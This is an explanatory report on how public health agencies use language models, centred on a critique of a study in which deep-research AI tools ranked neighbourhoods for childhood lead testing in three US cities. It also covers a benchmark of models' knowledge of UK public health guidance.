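# Language models as decision aids in public health: when detailed, plausible reports diverge from verified data

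## What do health agencies use language models for, and how can a report be wrong?

Public health agencies track disease in whole populations and decide where to send limited money, staff and supplies. Many now give their employees large language models (LLMs, or "models" for short), which are programs that write an answer by predicting what comes next, using patterns from very large amounts of text. Some products can also search the web for half an hour and return a long report with references. An agency may use such a report as a decision aid, a tool that informs a decision a person or agency formally makes.

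The agency often has verified data on the same problem. These are counts and rates that a responsible body collects and publishes, such as a health department's blood test results. A report diverges from those data when its statements or recommendations differ from what the data show or imply. In 2025, researchers examined this by having models distribute childhood lead tests across three US cities.

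### From a question to a cited report

A language model writes text one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats. *Large Language Models as Information Sources* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a traditional search engine, which retrieves existing documents. A model generates health figures the same way it generates sentences. If someone asks a model without access to other sources how many children in a district have high blood lead, it can write a plausible number without looking it up. The number may be right, particularly if it appeared often in the training text. Counts that a department published after the training text ends are not included in it.

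In retrieval, the software runs a search and copies passages from the pages it finds into the model's input, and the model writes its answer from the question and those passages. *Large Language Models at Population Scale*, a survey posted in June 2026 by Tang, Wang and colleagues, describes retrieval as especially important for fact-checking, interpreting guidelines and supporting policy, because it ties the output to external evidence. Retrieval also brings in newer figures. The model still writes by prediction, so it can miscopy a number from a page or attach it to the wrong source.

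Deep research mode, a setting in several commercial products, runs many rounds of retrieval in sequence. *Considerations for Agentic Research in Public Health*, guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for state, tribal, local and territorial agencies, describes tools that plan and carry out multi-step research across the web. These tools can begin by asking the user to clarify the request. They then search, adjust their approach as results come in, and combine material from many sources into a report with citations.

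The same CDC guidance advises against using deep research when the necessary information is behind a paywall or login, and gives surveillance databases as an example. This matters for decisions about resources, because a report on where a problem is worst may draw on news stories, old papers and public dashboards but miss the agency's current counts, which the software cannot access. CDC also advises against using the tools for work that needs statistical precision, such as calculating the incidence of a disease.

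### Decisions about whole populations

Public health authorities decide when to declare an outbreak, how to share out scarce vaccines, where to place tests and which programmes receive grants. Tang and colleagues argue that a model's mistake in a clinic may harm a single patient, while a false epidemic alert can affect an entire population.

Suppose a health department has 5,000 test kits and ranks districts by need. A single mistake that ranks a district too low affects every child there. Because the supply is fixed, kits sent to the wrong district are unavailable to the right one. This is misallocation, sending resources where they do less good than they would under another feasible distribution. It can be hard to detect because a district with few tests records few cases, and next year's figures may then seem to justify giving it few tests again.

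Most research on language models in public health has dealt with other topics. Tang and colleagues reviewed 192 papers from 2023 to early 2026 and sorted them by public health task and by what the model did (their counts by task add up to 188).

| Public health task | Papers | Most common job for the model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 53 | Extracting facts from text (37 papers) | Turning outbreak news into structured records |
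| Epidemic forecasting | 18 | Forecasting (10) | Predicting influenza trends |
| Health information and communication | 52 | Extracting facts from text (28) | Classifying vaccine misinformation |
| Health equity | 22 | Auditing (8) | Testing models for bias |
| Intervention and practice | 18 | Communicating with people (8) | Chatbots for HIV prevention |
| Governance and policy | 25 | Simulation (8) | Trying out policies in a simulated epidemic |

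The table has no row for allocation, which comes up mainly in experimental work, such as studies of software agents that coordinate interventions across regions linked by travel. Tang and colleagues caution that accurate forecasts do not guarantee reliable decision support when a recommendation can change behaviour or move resources. A deep research report on where to put tests combines several of these jobs. The model extracts figures from text, compares places and addresses policymakers, so a mistake in the extraction can carry through to the recommendation.

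The survey counts published papers, which are not evidence that any agency uses the methods they describe. The agencies' own inventories and surveys are better evidence of use.

### What agencies do with the tools

CDC says it was the first US federal agency to give all its staff a generative AI chatbot, in 2023. As of January 2025, the agency's internal tool, ChatCDC, extracted information from long texts, generated software code and recommended edits to documents (Government Executive, 2025). CDC's parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), made ChatGPT available across the department in September 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA*.

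The department's inventory for 2025 lists about 450 uses of AI of all kinds (The Pharma Letter, *US health agency ramps up AI use as transparency gaps persist*, 2026). That was 65% more than a year earlier, and over half were still pilots or had not yet started (FedScoop, *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*). CDC's entries roughly doubled, from 50 to 103, according to figures its acting deputy chief AI officer presented (Rogers, *Considerations for GenAI Adoption*). Newer projects include a plan to learn how staff use more sophisticated tools (Kelley, *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots*, June 2026) and a test of AI on public records requests (Robles, *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website*, November 30, 2026).

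Health agencies use language models mostly for office work. CDC's *Considerations for Generative AI in Public Health* estimates that the agency's internal tool saves more than 41,000 staff hours a year, mainly in content creation and coding. The estimate comes from an unpublished analysis that relies partly on industry benchmarks for time saved, so it is better evidence of heavy use than of good results. The document also describes a state health department with more than 60 hours of recorded planning meetings. A model could summarise a session and identify its themes in about 1.5 hours, compared with an estimated seven by hand. Staff then checked the themes and extracted the key quotations themselves. CDC advises treating generative AI as "a drafting and synthesis aid, not an authority".

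State and local surveys show the same pattern. The Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO) asked roughly forty agencies what they used AI for. In ASTHO's *The State of AI in Public Health* (2026), 30% named administrative efficiency, 30% also named writing content and reports (an agency could name both), and 14% named disease surveillance, anomaly detection or predictive modelling. About a third used no AI.

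Use seems to be more common, and less formal, in Ohio's local health districts. Schott and Warner (2026) report in *AI Adoption in Ohio’s Local Health Districts* that 83% of the districts responding to a February survey knew of AI use among their staff, while 28% had a written policy and a third could not name a clear owner for AI decisions. Only 54 of the state's 111 districts replied, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to do so.

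The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) described three language model projects in *How we are pioneering artificial intelligence applications in public health* (2025). One picked out themes in over 1,600 survey responses from people living with HIV. Another screened online reviews for signs of food poisoning, though UKHSA said problems with data access and quality hindered wider use. The third compares draft guidance with existing guidance and flags conflicts, with over 90% accuracy in early internal tests. All three extract or compare text, and none recommends where resources should go.

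There is much less evidence of models advising on allocation, and the existing examples are borderline. CDC has piloted OpenAI's Deep Research. The inventory entry, which FedScoop quotes, cites an internal study in which "94% of prompts resulted in successful, high-quality reports", most of them within 30 minutes. That is the share of satisfactory reports, which may differ from the share whose figures or recommendations agreed with surveillance data. CDC's acting chief AI officer, Travis Hoppe, told FedScoop that staff commonly spend three to four hours researching a subject in depth. He also said that the internal study had found places where the tool fell short. FedScoop's *CDC releases AI strategy, guidance with eye toward ‘agentic’ uses* reports that the agency already uses a deep research tool to speed up reviews of literature, data and policy that inform its decisions.

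CDC's guidance on deep research recommends it for strategic planning, grant writing and community health assessments, provided that an expert validates the output. A community health assessment describes an area's main health problems and helps a department set priorities among them, so a draft can easily contain a ranking. A request for a summary can also become a request for a decision. The guidance warns agencies against using the tools for legal decisions, yet it includes a sample prompt to "decide whether it is impermissible" for CDC to accept certain contract terms.

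Grants are the most direct case of AI affecting access to funding, though the AI screens for keywords and does not estimate need. NOTUS reported in June 2026, in a story that Spotlight PA (2026) and Stocktonia also carried, that every HHS funding notice must pass an AI screening for unwelcome keywords, including "harm reduction" and "gender", before political appointees and the White House budget office review it. NOTUS did not identify the software as a language model, and it attributed the resulting delays to the review process as a whole. HHS said that all notices follow the standard process.

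A report to UKHSA's advisory board describes an AI system, on trial alongside standard practice, that helps staff identify people born in high-risk countries who are eligible for tuberculosis screening. None of these accounts describes an agency that has sent out tests or vaccines because a model's report recommended it. A report is more likely to influence such decisions indirectly, when a member of staff asks for a briefing, the briefing contains a ranked list, and a manager with little time adopts the list.

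### Five kinds of divergence

An invented city will serve to show how such a briefing can go wrong. Last year its health department recorded 90 children with elevated blood lead among 6,000 tests in the Eastside district, and 60 among 1,000 tests in Harbour. Lead prevalence, the number of children with elevated blood lead per 1,000 tests, is therefore 15 in Eastside and 60 in Harbour. A model's report on the city could diverge from these data in five ways:

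- A false number: the report gives Harbour's prevalence as 16 per 1,000.
- An outdated number: the report gives 35 per 1,000 as Harbour's current rate, which was correct six years ago.
- A fabricated citation: the report credits the figure of 60 to a Harbour child health survey that does not exist.
- An unsupported citation: the report links the figure of 60 to a real state web page that explains how to book a test and contains no rates.
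- A wrong ranking from correct numbers: the report gives all the counts correctly, then puts Eastside first for new tests because it has more cases.

A short calculation shows the error in the ranking. Suppose the department has 500 more tests and wants to find as many affected children as it can. If the untested children resemble those already tested, the 500 tests would find about 8 children with elevated lead in Eastside (500 × 15/1,000 = 7.5) or 30 in Harbour. Eastside has more recorded cases mainly because the department did six times as many tests there.

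The same ranking could be right for a different purpose. If the department were assigning nurses to visit children it had already identified, Eastside's 90 cases would be a good reason to put it first. A ranking is wrong only relative to an aim, so the agency has to state its aim before anyone can show the mistake. One way to state it is to have staff compute a baseline ranking from verified data, using a stated formula, and compare it with the model's recommendation.

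Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem in focus groups with ten public health professionals and ten members of the public, who discussed answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview on vaccines, opioid use disorder and partner violence. The nine types of low-quality information they identified include outdated conclusions and incorrect prioritisation. Participants noted that models often answer in lists, which can imply an order of importance that nobody intended. The groups were small and looked at answers to ordinary health questions, so the study does not show how often an agency's report would contain this fault. It does support treating bad prioritisation as a separate kind of error, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that fact-checking alone cannot address it.

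Checking references works reasonably well on the rest of the list. A reviewer who looks for the Harbour survey will not find it, and one who opens the state web page will see that it contains no rates. A reviewer can spot an old figure from the date on its source, and can usually spot a false one by comparing it with the cited page, unless that page is wrong too. The Eastside recommendation would pass all of these checks, because its counts are real, current and present in the department's records. The mistake is in how the districts were ranked from those counts, and a reviewer can find it only by redoing the ranking.

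## What happened when models were asked to distribute lead tests?

In *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?*, Afane, Wang and Chen (2025) asked five commercial AI tools which neighbourhoods should get 1,000 blood lead test kits for children in each of three cities, Chicago, New York and Washington, D.C. The researchers compared the answers with the areas of greatest need according to the cities' own data. The tools' top choices included fewer than half of those areas. None of the five tools put West Englewood in its top three for Chicago, although it has one of the city's two highest rates of elevated blood lead.

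Lead harms the developing brain, and researchers have found no safe level. Children are usually exposed through old paint. Most children with elevated levels have no symptoms, so only a blood test can find them, according to the New York City Department of Health and Mental Hygiene's *Progress in Preventing Elevated Blood Lead Levels in New York City* (2024). Chicago's health officials recommend a test at ages one, two and three, but 11% of the city's children born in 2017 had all three and 26% had none, according to the Chicago Department of Public Health's *Childhood Lead Poisoning Prevention & Data Report* (2023). Deciding where to send extra test kits is therefore a realistic task for a health department.

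### The data behind the comparison

The study covers 136 neighbourhoods. The paper does not give the number in each city, but it can be worked out from other documents. The Chicago health department lists 77 community areas. An earlier paper, *Analyzing and Optimizing the Distribution of Blood Lead Level Testing for Children* (Afane and Chen, 2025), divides New York into 42 neighbourhoods. That leaves 17 for Washington, where the units are ZIP codes (US postal areas).

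For Chicago, the researchers used Illinois's lead surveillance system, which collects test results from healthcare providers. For New York, they cite the health department's 2024 report to the City Council, and for Washington, the city's lead screening report for fiscal year 2022. Insurance figures came from the US Census Bureau. An elevated result meant at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in Chicago and New York, and at least 3.5 in Washington. Because these thresholds differ, rates can't be compared between cities, but rankings within a city are not affected.

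The 2024 report cited for New York does not fully match the comparison. It uses 3.5 as its cut-off for children, and its text gives rates for the whole city and by poverty level but not by neighbourhood. The neighbourhood figures probably came from the city's online data portal, which Afane and Chen had used before. The portal's data then ran only to 2021. If so, the New York comparison uses older figures than the citation suggests.

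The units are also unclear. Afane and colleagues say they report lead prevalence per 1,000 tests in all three cities, but the Chicago values are almost certainly percentages. They describe nine Chicago neighbourhoods with a prevalence of "4 or more" as the worst affected, yet the citywide rate in 2021 was 1.8%, or 18 per 1,000.

Much of the paper concerns insurance. Public insurance in the US is mainly Medicaid, for people on low incomes, and Medicare, for people aged 65 and over. The researchers found that neighbourhoods where more residents have public insurance tend to have higher lead prevalence. The correlation was 0.63 in Chicago, 0.46 in New York and 0.41 in Washington (0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one). In the paper's own table, rented homes (0.62) and peeling paint (0.59) correlate more strongly with prevalence than public insurance does (0.50 on average),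 although the researchers describe insurance as a stronger indicator than housing conditions.

They treat insurance type as a sign of poverty and poor housing that an agency can look up even where few children have been tested. They do not argue that it causes lead exposure.

### The Priority Score

The researchers combined three measures into an index of need, the Priority Score:

Priority Score = α × P + β × U + γ × H

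P is lead prevalence, U is the percentage of children untested, and H is the percentage of residents with public insurance. The researchers set α, the weight on prevalence, at 0.5. They derived the other two weights, β and γ, from the correlation between public insurance and prevalence, so that insurance would count for more in cities where that correlation was stronger.

The paper gives two different rules for setting the weights α, β and γ. Its example uses α = 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6. In the text, γ is the correlation multiplied by (1 − α), which gives 0.3, and β is (1 − α) × (1 − γ), which gives 0.35, so the weights add up to 1.15. In the published algorithm, γ is the correlation itself, 0.6, which lowers β to 0.2, and the weights add up to 1.3. The intended values may have been γ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, which would make the weights add up to 1.

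The weights don't have to add up to 1, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves the order unchanged. Their relative sizes, however, can affect the order. The algorithm gives public insurance more weight than lead prevalence and three times as much as untested children, while the text's rule gives it less weight than either.

Suppose two neighbourhoods, Northside and Southside, both score 6 out of 10 for prevalence. Northside scores 8 for untested children and 4 for public insurance, while Southside scores 4 and 8. Northside ranks first under the text's weights, 7.0 to 6.8, but Southside ranks first under the algorithm's weights, 8.6 to 7.0.

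The formula also adds prevalence to two percentages, so the result depends on the unit used for prevalence. On the health department's map, prevalence among one- and two-year-olds in West Englewood is between 6% and 7%. With a weight of 0.5, that adds about 3 points to the score if prevalence is a percentage and about 33 if it is a rate per 1,000. The area's public insurance share of 46% adds 14 points under the text's rule and 29 under the algorithm's. So in Chicago, where the figures seem to be percentages, insurance could count for far more than lead prevalence. The top area in each city has a published score of exactly 10.0, which means the researchers rescaled the scores. They do not explain how, so another team would be unable to reproduce the scores from the paper alone.

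These faults affect the AI test less than they might have, because the researchers used the scores only to help choose three target areas in each city:

- Chicago: Englewood, West Englewood and Austin
- New York: Greenpoint, Borough Park and Bedford-Stuyvesant
- Washington: ZIP codes 20011, 20020 and 20002

They report that historical lead data also support these choices. The data support Englewood, West Englewood and Greenpoint well, and Washington's ZIP code 20020 less well.

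### What the tools had to do

Each tool received the same request, with only the name of the city changed. The tool had to carry out deep research, rank neighbourhoods by four criteria, and then recommend a number of kits for each one. The criteria were the number of untested children, historical lead prevalence, typical rates of elevated blood lead per 1,000 tests, and the percentage of residents with public insurance, described in the request as "a strong indicator of community vulnerability".

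The request included no data, so each tool had to find the figures itself before deciding how to combine them. A poor list could therefore come from bad searching, bad weighing or both. The request also didn't include weights for the criteria or an aim, such as finding as many affected children as possible, so two competent analysts could have produced different lists from the same figures.

The request also differs from the Priority Score by referring to the number of untested children rather than their percentage. A populous district can have the most untested children in a city even if its percentage is ordinary. Afane and colleagues criticise several tools for favouring Washington ZIP codes with higher population density, but the first criterion in the request also favours populous places.

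The researchers tested five configurations, each a model in a particular product setting. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5 ran in deep research mode and in agent mode, which works through a task step by step and calls other software routines. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 ran in deep research mode and with extended thinking, which the researchers describe as another setting for long searches and reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ran only in deep research mode. Flash was a lighter model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the comparison between companies was uneven.

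### Which areas the tools chose

The paper gives the top three areas from each configuration, with the number of kits for each. A dagger marks the target areas.

| Configuration | Chicago | New York | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5, deep research | Austin† 150; Englewood† 110; North Lawndale 90 | Borough Park† 170; Williamsburg–Bushwick 135; Hunts Point–Mott Haven 120 | 20020† 180; 20011† 180; 20002† 140 |
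| ChatGPT 5, agent mode | South Lawndale 120; Austin† 112; Englewood† 96 | Greenpoint† 49; Williamsburg–Bushwick 31; East New York 30 | 20020† 110; 20011† 107; 20019 85 |
| Claude 4.5, deep research | Austin† 100; West Garfield Park 75; Humboldt Park 70 | Greenpoint† 120; Borough Park† 100; Hunts Point–Mott Haven 90 | 20032 150; 20019 150; 20010 100 |
| Claude 4.5, extended thinking | West Garfield Park 100; Austin† 100; Englewood† 100 | Bedford-Stuyvesant† 100; Mott Haven 80; East Harlem 80 | 20011† 120; 20020† 100; 20032 100 |
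| Gemini 2.5 Flash, deep research | North Lawndale 112; Englewood† 112; West Garfield Park 107 | Hunts Point–Mott Haven 95; High Bridge–Morrisania 88; Crotona–Tremont 79 | 20032 255; 20019 250; 20002† 150 |

The study's accuracy score is the share of target areas that a configuration placed in its top three, in any order. Each configuration was scored on nine target areas, three in each city. Counting the daggers reproduces the published scores.

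| Configuration | Chicago | New York | Washington | Total of 9 | Published accuracy | Average run (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5, deep research | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.66 | 19.6 |
| ChatGPT 5, agent mode | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.55 | 23.0 |
| Claude 4.5, deep research | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.33 | 11.8 |
| Claude 4.5, extended thinking | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.55 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, deep research | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.22 | 3.1 |

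Together the tools found 21 of 45, or 0.47. The paper reports an average of 0.46 because it truncates the scores to two decimal places before averaging. The tools did worst in New York, where they found 5 of 15, compared with 8 of 15 in each of the other cities.

Claude 4.5 with extended thinking found as many target areas as ChatGPT 5 in agent mode in about a ninth of the time. Afane and colleagues conclude that longer runs do not necessarily give better rankings. The evidence for this is weak because the five configurations came from three companies and differ in more than speed. Also, the two slowest found 11 of 18 target areas, while the two fastest found 7.

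Most of the tools did much better than random guessing. Three areas picked at random would include, on average, 4% of the targets in Chicago (3 of 77), 7% in New York (3 of 42) and 18% in Washington (3 of 17), for an overall average of 0.10. Only Gemini's result is hard to distinguish from luck, since random picks would find two or more of the nine targets about one time in five. The tools evidently found some relevant information. But an agency would compare them with its own staff or a spreadsheet, and a spreadsheet that sorted neighbourhoods by the study's formula would score close to 1.0, because the targets were chosen partly using that formula.

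### What the top three leave out

The top-three lists account for about 5,100 of the 15,000 kits that the five configurations had to distribute. The paper does not report where the rest went. The accuracy score is therefore rough, because an area in fourth place counts the same as one that received no kits.

In New York, ChatGPT 5 in agent mode gave its top three neighbourhoods 49, 31 and 30 kits. If it distributed all 1,000, the remaining 890 must have gone to at least 30 other neighbourhoods, with no more than 30 kits each. Borough Park and Bedford-Stuyvesant could have received almost as many as East New York. The tool spread its kits thinly over most of the city, and the score counts this as a failure to find two of the three target areas.

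The paper's commentary does not always match its table. According to the text, the tools typically ranked Englewood fourth to sixth, but the table has it in the top three for four of the five configurations. The sentence may have been meant to describe West Englewood. If so, several tools ranked West Englewood moderately high, and the study's most prominent error would be less serious than it sounds.

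The paper also counts South Lawndale as a poor choice by ChatGPT 5 in agent mode, on the grounds that its lead prevalence is comparatively low. But an earlier passage on the Priority Score results lists South Lawndale among Chicago's "critical areas for intervention". Both descriptions could be right if South Lawndale is in the top ten but outside the top three, but then sending kits there is only a small error.

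Some misses may come from neighbourhood names. *Kids in These Neighborhoods Are Way More Likely to Be Exposed*, a local news story from Bklyner, reports that city data put Borough Park and Greenpoint highest for childhood lead, and that the area called Greenpoint in those data included much of Williamsburg. Both ChatGPT 5 configurations chose Williamsburg–Bushwick, which the city counts as a separate neighbourhood. A tool that read about high lead levels in Williamsburg could easily have assigned them to the wrong neighbourhood. That error would still send kits to the wrong place, but it differs from overlooking the problem altogether.

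The allocations to Hunts Point–Mott Haven are harder to justify, because Afane and colleagues describe its historical lead prevalence as very low compared with the target areas. Three configurations gave it between 90 and 120 kits, and a fourth gave 80 to Mott Haven. Afane and Chen report that 97 of 3,760 tests in Greenpoint found elevated lead in 2021, about 26 per 1,000, but three of the five configurations left Greenpoint out of their top three.

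### Washington's figures

Most of the differences between the tools come from the Washington results. In Chicago and New York combined, four of the five configurations each found exactly three of the six target areas. The entire difference between ChatGPT 5's total of six and Claude 4.5 deep research's total of three comes from Washington.

According to Afane and colleagues, ZIP code 20011 has almost twice the lead prevalence of the next-highest ZIP code. They report that only Claude 4.5 with extended thinking gave it the most kits and that both ChatGPT 5 configurations placed it second. Their table shows that ChatGPT 5 came closer to ranking it first than this suggests. In deep research mode it gave 180 kits each to 20011 and 20020, and in agent mode it gave 20011 three fewer kits than 20020. Claude 4.5 in deep research mode and Gemini left 20011 out of their top three.

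How serious that error was depends on whether 20011 leads by rate or only by number of cases. The study used the report for fiscal year 2022. A later edition, the D.C. Department of Energy and Environment's *District of Columbia Childhood Lead Screening Report Fiscal Year 2024* (2026), lists both for each ZIP code. The city published it in May 2026, so the tools could not have read it, but it can be used to check the choice of targets. The figures below cover every ZIP code that any tool put in its top three. The last two columns come from dividing and subtracting the city's numbers.

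| ZIP code | Confirmed cases | Children tested | Cases per 1,000 tested | Children not tested that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20011† | 25 | 1,968 | 12.7 | 7,443 |
| 20019 | 16 | 1,316 | 12.2 | 5,960 |
| 20002† | 15 | 1,222 | 12.3 | 6,776 |
| 20020† | 14 | 1,262 | 11.1 | 5,402 |
| 20032 | 5 | 888 | 5.6 | 3,938 |
| 20010 | 4 | 759 | 5.3 | 2,873 |

ZIP code 20011 has far more cases than any other, but its rate is only slightly above those of 20002 and 20019. It also has the most children, and Washington tested more of them there than anywhere else. In its report, the city singles out 20002, 20011, 20019 and 20020 for relatively high numbers and percentages of cases, but does not formally rank ZIP codes. Unless the 2022 rates were very different, the study's "almost twice" probably describes a count, even though the paper defines prevalence as a rate.

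The Priority Score is another reason to suspect this. The published scores for Washington are 10.0 for ZIP code 20011, 6.1 for 20020 and 4.1 for 20002. If we apply the text's rule to the 2024 rates, the percentage of children not tested that year and the study's own insurance figures, the scores are about 44, 49 and 48, in the same order. ZIP code 20011 drops from first to last, and the algorithm's weights also put it last. The years differ, and the researchers may have counted untested children another way. But the wide lead of 20011 in the published scores is hard to explain unless counts entered the formula somewhere.

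What the tools got wrong also depends on whether kits are allocated by counts or by rates. If the goal is to reach the most untested children, 20011 comes first, and leaving it out would be a large mistake. But on the 2024 figures, there is little reason to prefer it to 20002 or 20019 if the goal is to find the most cases per 100 kits.

Selecting ZIP code 20019 is the most doubtful of the tools' supposed errors. In the study, its prevalence is below the city average, but in the 2024 data its rate is 12.2 per 1,000, well above the average of 9.1. In the same data, it has more cases, a higher rate and more untested children than 20020, which is one of the targets. If 20019 replaced 20020 as a target, the tools would still find 21 of 45 areas in total, but their scores would change to 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3, and the gap between best and worst would shrink from four areas to two.

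Gemini assigned 505 of its 1,000 kits to ZIP codes 20032 and 20019, which the study describes as areas of below-average prevalence where more than 40% of residents have public insurance. The request had called public insurance a strong indicator, which partly explains Gemini's choice. But 20020 was missing from Gemini's top three, even though it has a higher share of residents with public insurance (56%) and higher prevalence in the study's data. The 255 kits for 20032 look like a misallocation on either year's figures.

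Even so, most of the tools' Washington choices were reasonable places to look for lead. In 2024 the city ran an advertising campaign for lead testing aimed at five ZIP codes: 20002, 20011, 20019, 20020 and 20032. Fourteen of the fifteen Washington choices in the table are on that list.

City data also have faults. The Washington report gives a rate of 0.33% for ZIP code 20008, but its own counts, 4 cases among 329 children, give 1.2%. New York's health department advises caution with its figures for 2020 to 2023, because fewer children were tested during the pandemic and many families left the city. In Chicago, only 26% of children with an elevated finger-prick result in 2021 then had the more reliable test, which uses blood from a vein. Small differences between neighbourhoods may come from who was tested and how, so a tool that swaps two neighbourhoods with similar rates in a ranking has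 not necessarily made a mistake.

### The researchers' two explanations

Afane and colleagues attribute the poor rankings to outdated data and narrative sources. They report that the tools frequently cited old figures even when the same source had newer ones, and that the rankings were influenced by articles that described a neighbourhood as vulnerable without giving any measurements.

Both explanations are plausible. Hunts Point–Mott Haven, for instance, is in the South Bronx, which has had decades of coverage about poverty and pollution. A search for vulnerable neighbourhoods in New York would turn up many articles about it, regardless of its blood lead results. The same would apply to well-known poor areas on Chicago's West Side, such as North Lawndale and West Garfield Park.

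The paper does not report how many citations the researchers checked, how many were out of date or how many lacked data, and it reproduces none of the tools' reports. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the error came from outdated citations and how much from citations that lacked data. A tool could also cite an old figure and still produce the right ranking, since neighbourhoods with old housing tend to keep their place from year to year. Afane and Chen found that several New York neighbourhoods had rates above the city average throughout 2005–2021.

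The researchers could have given the tools the cities' tables and repeated the request. If the tools then ranked West Englewood near the top, the original problem would have been finding the data. If they still ranked West Garfield Park higher, the problem would have been how they used the data. The distinction matters to an agency because it can supply its own data much more easily than it can change how a model combines them.

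The researchers also write in their conclusion that the tools' reports "often appeared detailed and well-supported" but departed substantially from the data. The description of how the reports appeared is the researchers' own impression. They did not measure how convincing anyone found the reports or ask health officials to read them.

### Repeat runs, human planners and newer models

The paper reports one list per configuration and city. Language models choose words partly by chance, and a web search can return different pages on different days, so a second run might have produced a different top three. ChatGPT 5 in deep research mode led the next two configurations by one area, which is worth 0.11 on the accuracy score, and repeat runs could easily reverse that lead.

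No human planner did the same task, so the study cannot show whether the tools do better or worse than current practice, which may itself be poor. Afane and Chen found that the number of lead tests in each New York neighbourhood closely followed its child population, with little adjustment for risk. In 2021 Greenpoint and South Beach had nearly the same number of tests, but testing found 97 cases in Greenpoint and 12 in South Beach. They estimated that moving tests towards higher-risk neighbourhoods would find about 14% more cases across the city without more testing. A tool that found only half of the highest-need areas might still improve on a distribution by population, but nobody has compared the two.

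The study also did not measure health outcomes. No agency distributed kits based on the tools' output, and the researchers did not estimate how many children with elevated lead each distribution would have found or missed.

Afane and colleagues posted the paper on 23 November 2025, and all three companies have since replaced the models it tested. The researchers expected models to improve and recommended testing new releases as they appear, but no retest seems to have been published. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) cites the lead study and includes a newer model, GPT-5.6-Terra, but it examines judgments about fairness. Each model played one of four pirates dividing treasure and judged whether its own share was acceptable. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the matching human participant 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a much smaller model. This suggests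 that newer models will not necessarily match people's judgments about fair division, but it doesn't show whether they would find the right lead data for Chicago.

### Which findings hold up

The study does not support a ranking of the five products, because their order depends on single runs, one city and whether 20020 or 20019 counts as a target. Its figure of 0.47 is calculated correctly but does not measure how well the tools distributed 15,000 kits, because the published results omit two-thirds of the kits. The treatment of 20011 is a clear failure only if an agency aims to reach as many children as possible.

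The general finding is more secure. Every configuration left at least three of the nine target areas out of its top-three lists, even though all three cities publish data on childhood lead. Changing the doubtful Washington target does not alter the total. Different weights in the Priority Score would not justify choosing Hunts Point–Mott Haven over Greenpoint for an agency that wanted to find children with elevated lead. An agency using one of these tools in late 2025 could not have assumed that a long search would identify the places that ranked highest in its own data.

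West Englewood is the clearest omission. The Chicago Department of Public Health reports that in 2021 it and neighbouring Englewood had the city's highest lead prevalence among one- and two-year-olds, more than six times that of the least affected areas. West Englewood also has one of Chicago's highest shares of residents with public insurance, so it would rank high under any reasonable weighting of lead and insurance. Four of the five tools put Englewood in their top three but left out West Englewood. They filled the remaining places with Austin, which is a target, and with North Lawndale, South Lawndale and West Garfield Park, which have lower lead prevalence than West Englewood.

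## Which public health tasks do models do well, and which badly?

The tools in the lead study had to find data, weigh it and produce a ranking for which no official version exists. Models do much better on narrower public health tasks. Tang and colleagues conclude from their survey that models are good at extracting health information from text but struggle with the reasoning that population-wide problems require. Test results on individual tasks broadly fit this conclusion, although some of the good results are weaker than the headline figures make them look.

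### Knowledge of official guidance

PubHealthBench measures how well models know the UK government's public health guidance, which covers topics from vaccine eligibility to radiation incidents. Harris, Grayson and colleagues at UKHSA describe how they built it in *Healthy LLMs?* (2025). The figures here come from the March 2026 version of their paper.

The researchers split 1,150 guidance documents into 20,488 sections. A model picked out the sections that contained a recommendation, and the researchers dropped the longest, which left 7,946. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, then wrote two multiple-choice questions about each section, each with one correct answer and six wrong ones. After an automated check for errors, the researchers removed questions on withdrawn guidance and evened out the mix of web pages and PDFs. The final set has 8,090 questions from 687 documents.

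Experts reviewed 800 of the questions and judged about 5.5% ambiguous or invalid, mostly because one of the "wrong" answers was equally good. The researchers therefore estimated that the highest achievable score was about 97%.

Five people also answered 600 of the questions between them and scored 88%. They could use a search engine but no AI, and the researchers encouraged them to spend no more than two minutes on each question. None of them was a public health specialist, so 88% is what a member of the public might manage in a quick search. An experienced health official might do better.

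The researchers tested 24 models without web search. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o1 scored over 90%. The models then answered 760 of the questions without seeing the options, and another model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether each answer was consistent with the official guidance. No model passed on more than 75% of these questions. The table gives both scores on the 760 questions for eight of the models.

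| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Free-form (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 91.8 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.2 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 88.3 | 70 |
| GPT-4.5 | 92.9 | 59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.8 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.4 | 58 |
| Phi-4 14B | 86.8 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1 | 19 |

GPT-4.5 had the best multiple-choice score but was 15 percentage points behind o1 on free-form answers, so a multiple-choice score is a poor guide to how a model will answer an ordinary question. A free-form question requires the model to recall the guidance and include everything important, without options that would let it recognise the right answer or rule out wrong ones. The main faults in the free-form answers were leaving out part of the guidance or contradicting it, and o1's mistakes often concerned the timing of an intervention. The five people did not take the free-form test, so o1's 74% cannot be compared with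 a human score.

Models also did better on questions about guidance for the public than on questions about guidance for professionals. On free-form questions, o1 passed 86% of the time for public guidance and about 70% for clinical and professional guidance, which agency staff are more likely to need.

Harris, writing in a personal capacity, says models might struggle with public health guidance because it changes often, other countries publish slightly different versions, and some of it covers rare situations that few other texts mention. Local surveillance figures are probably even harder for models, since a neighbourhood's lead rate changes every year and appears in very few documents.

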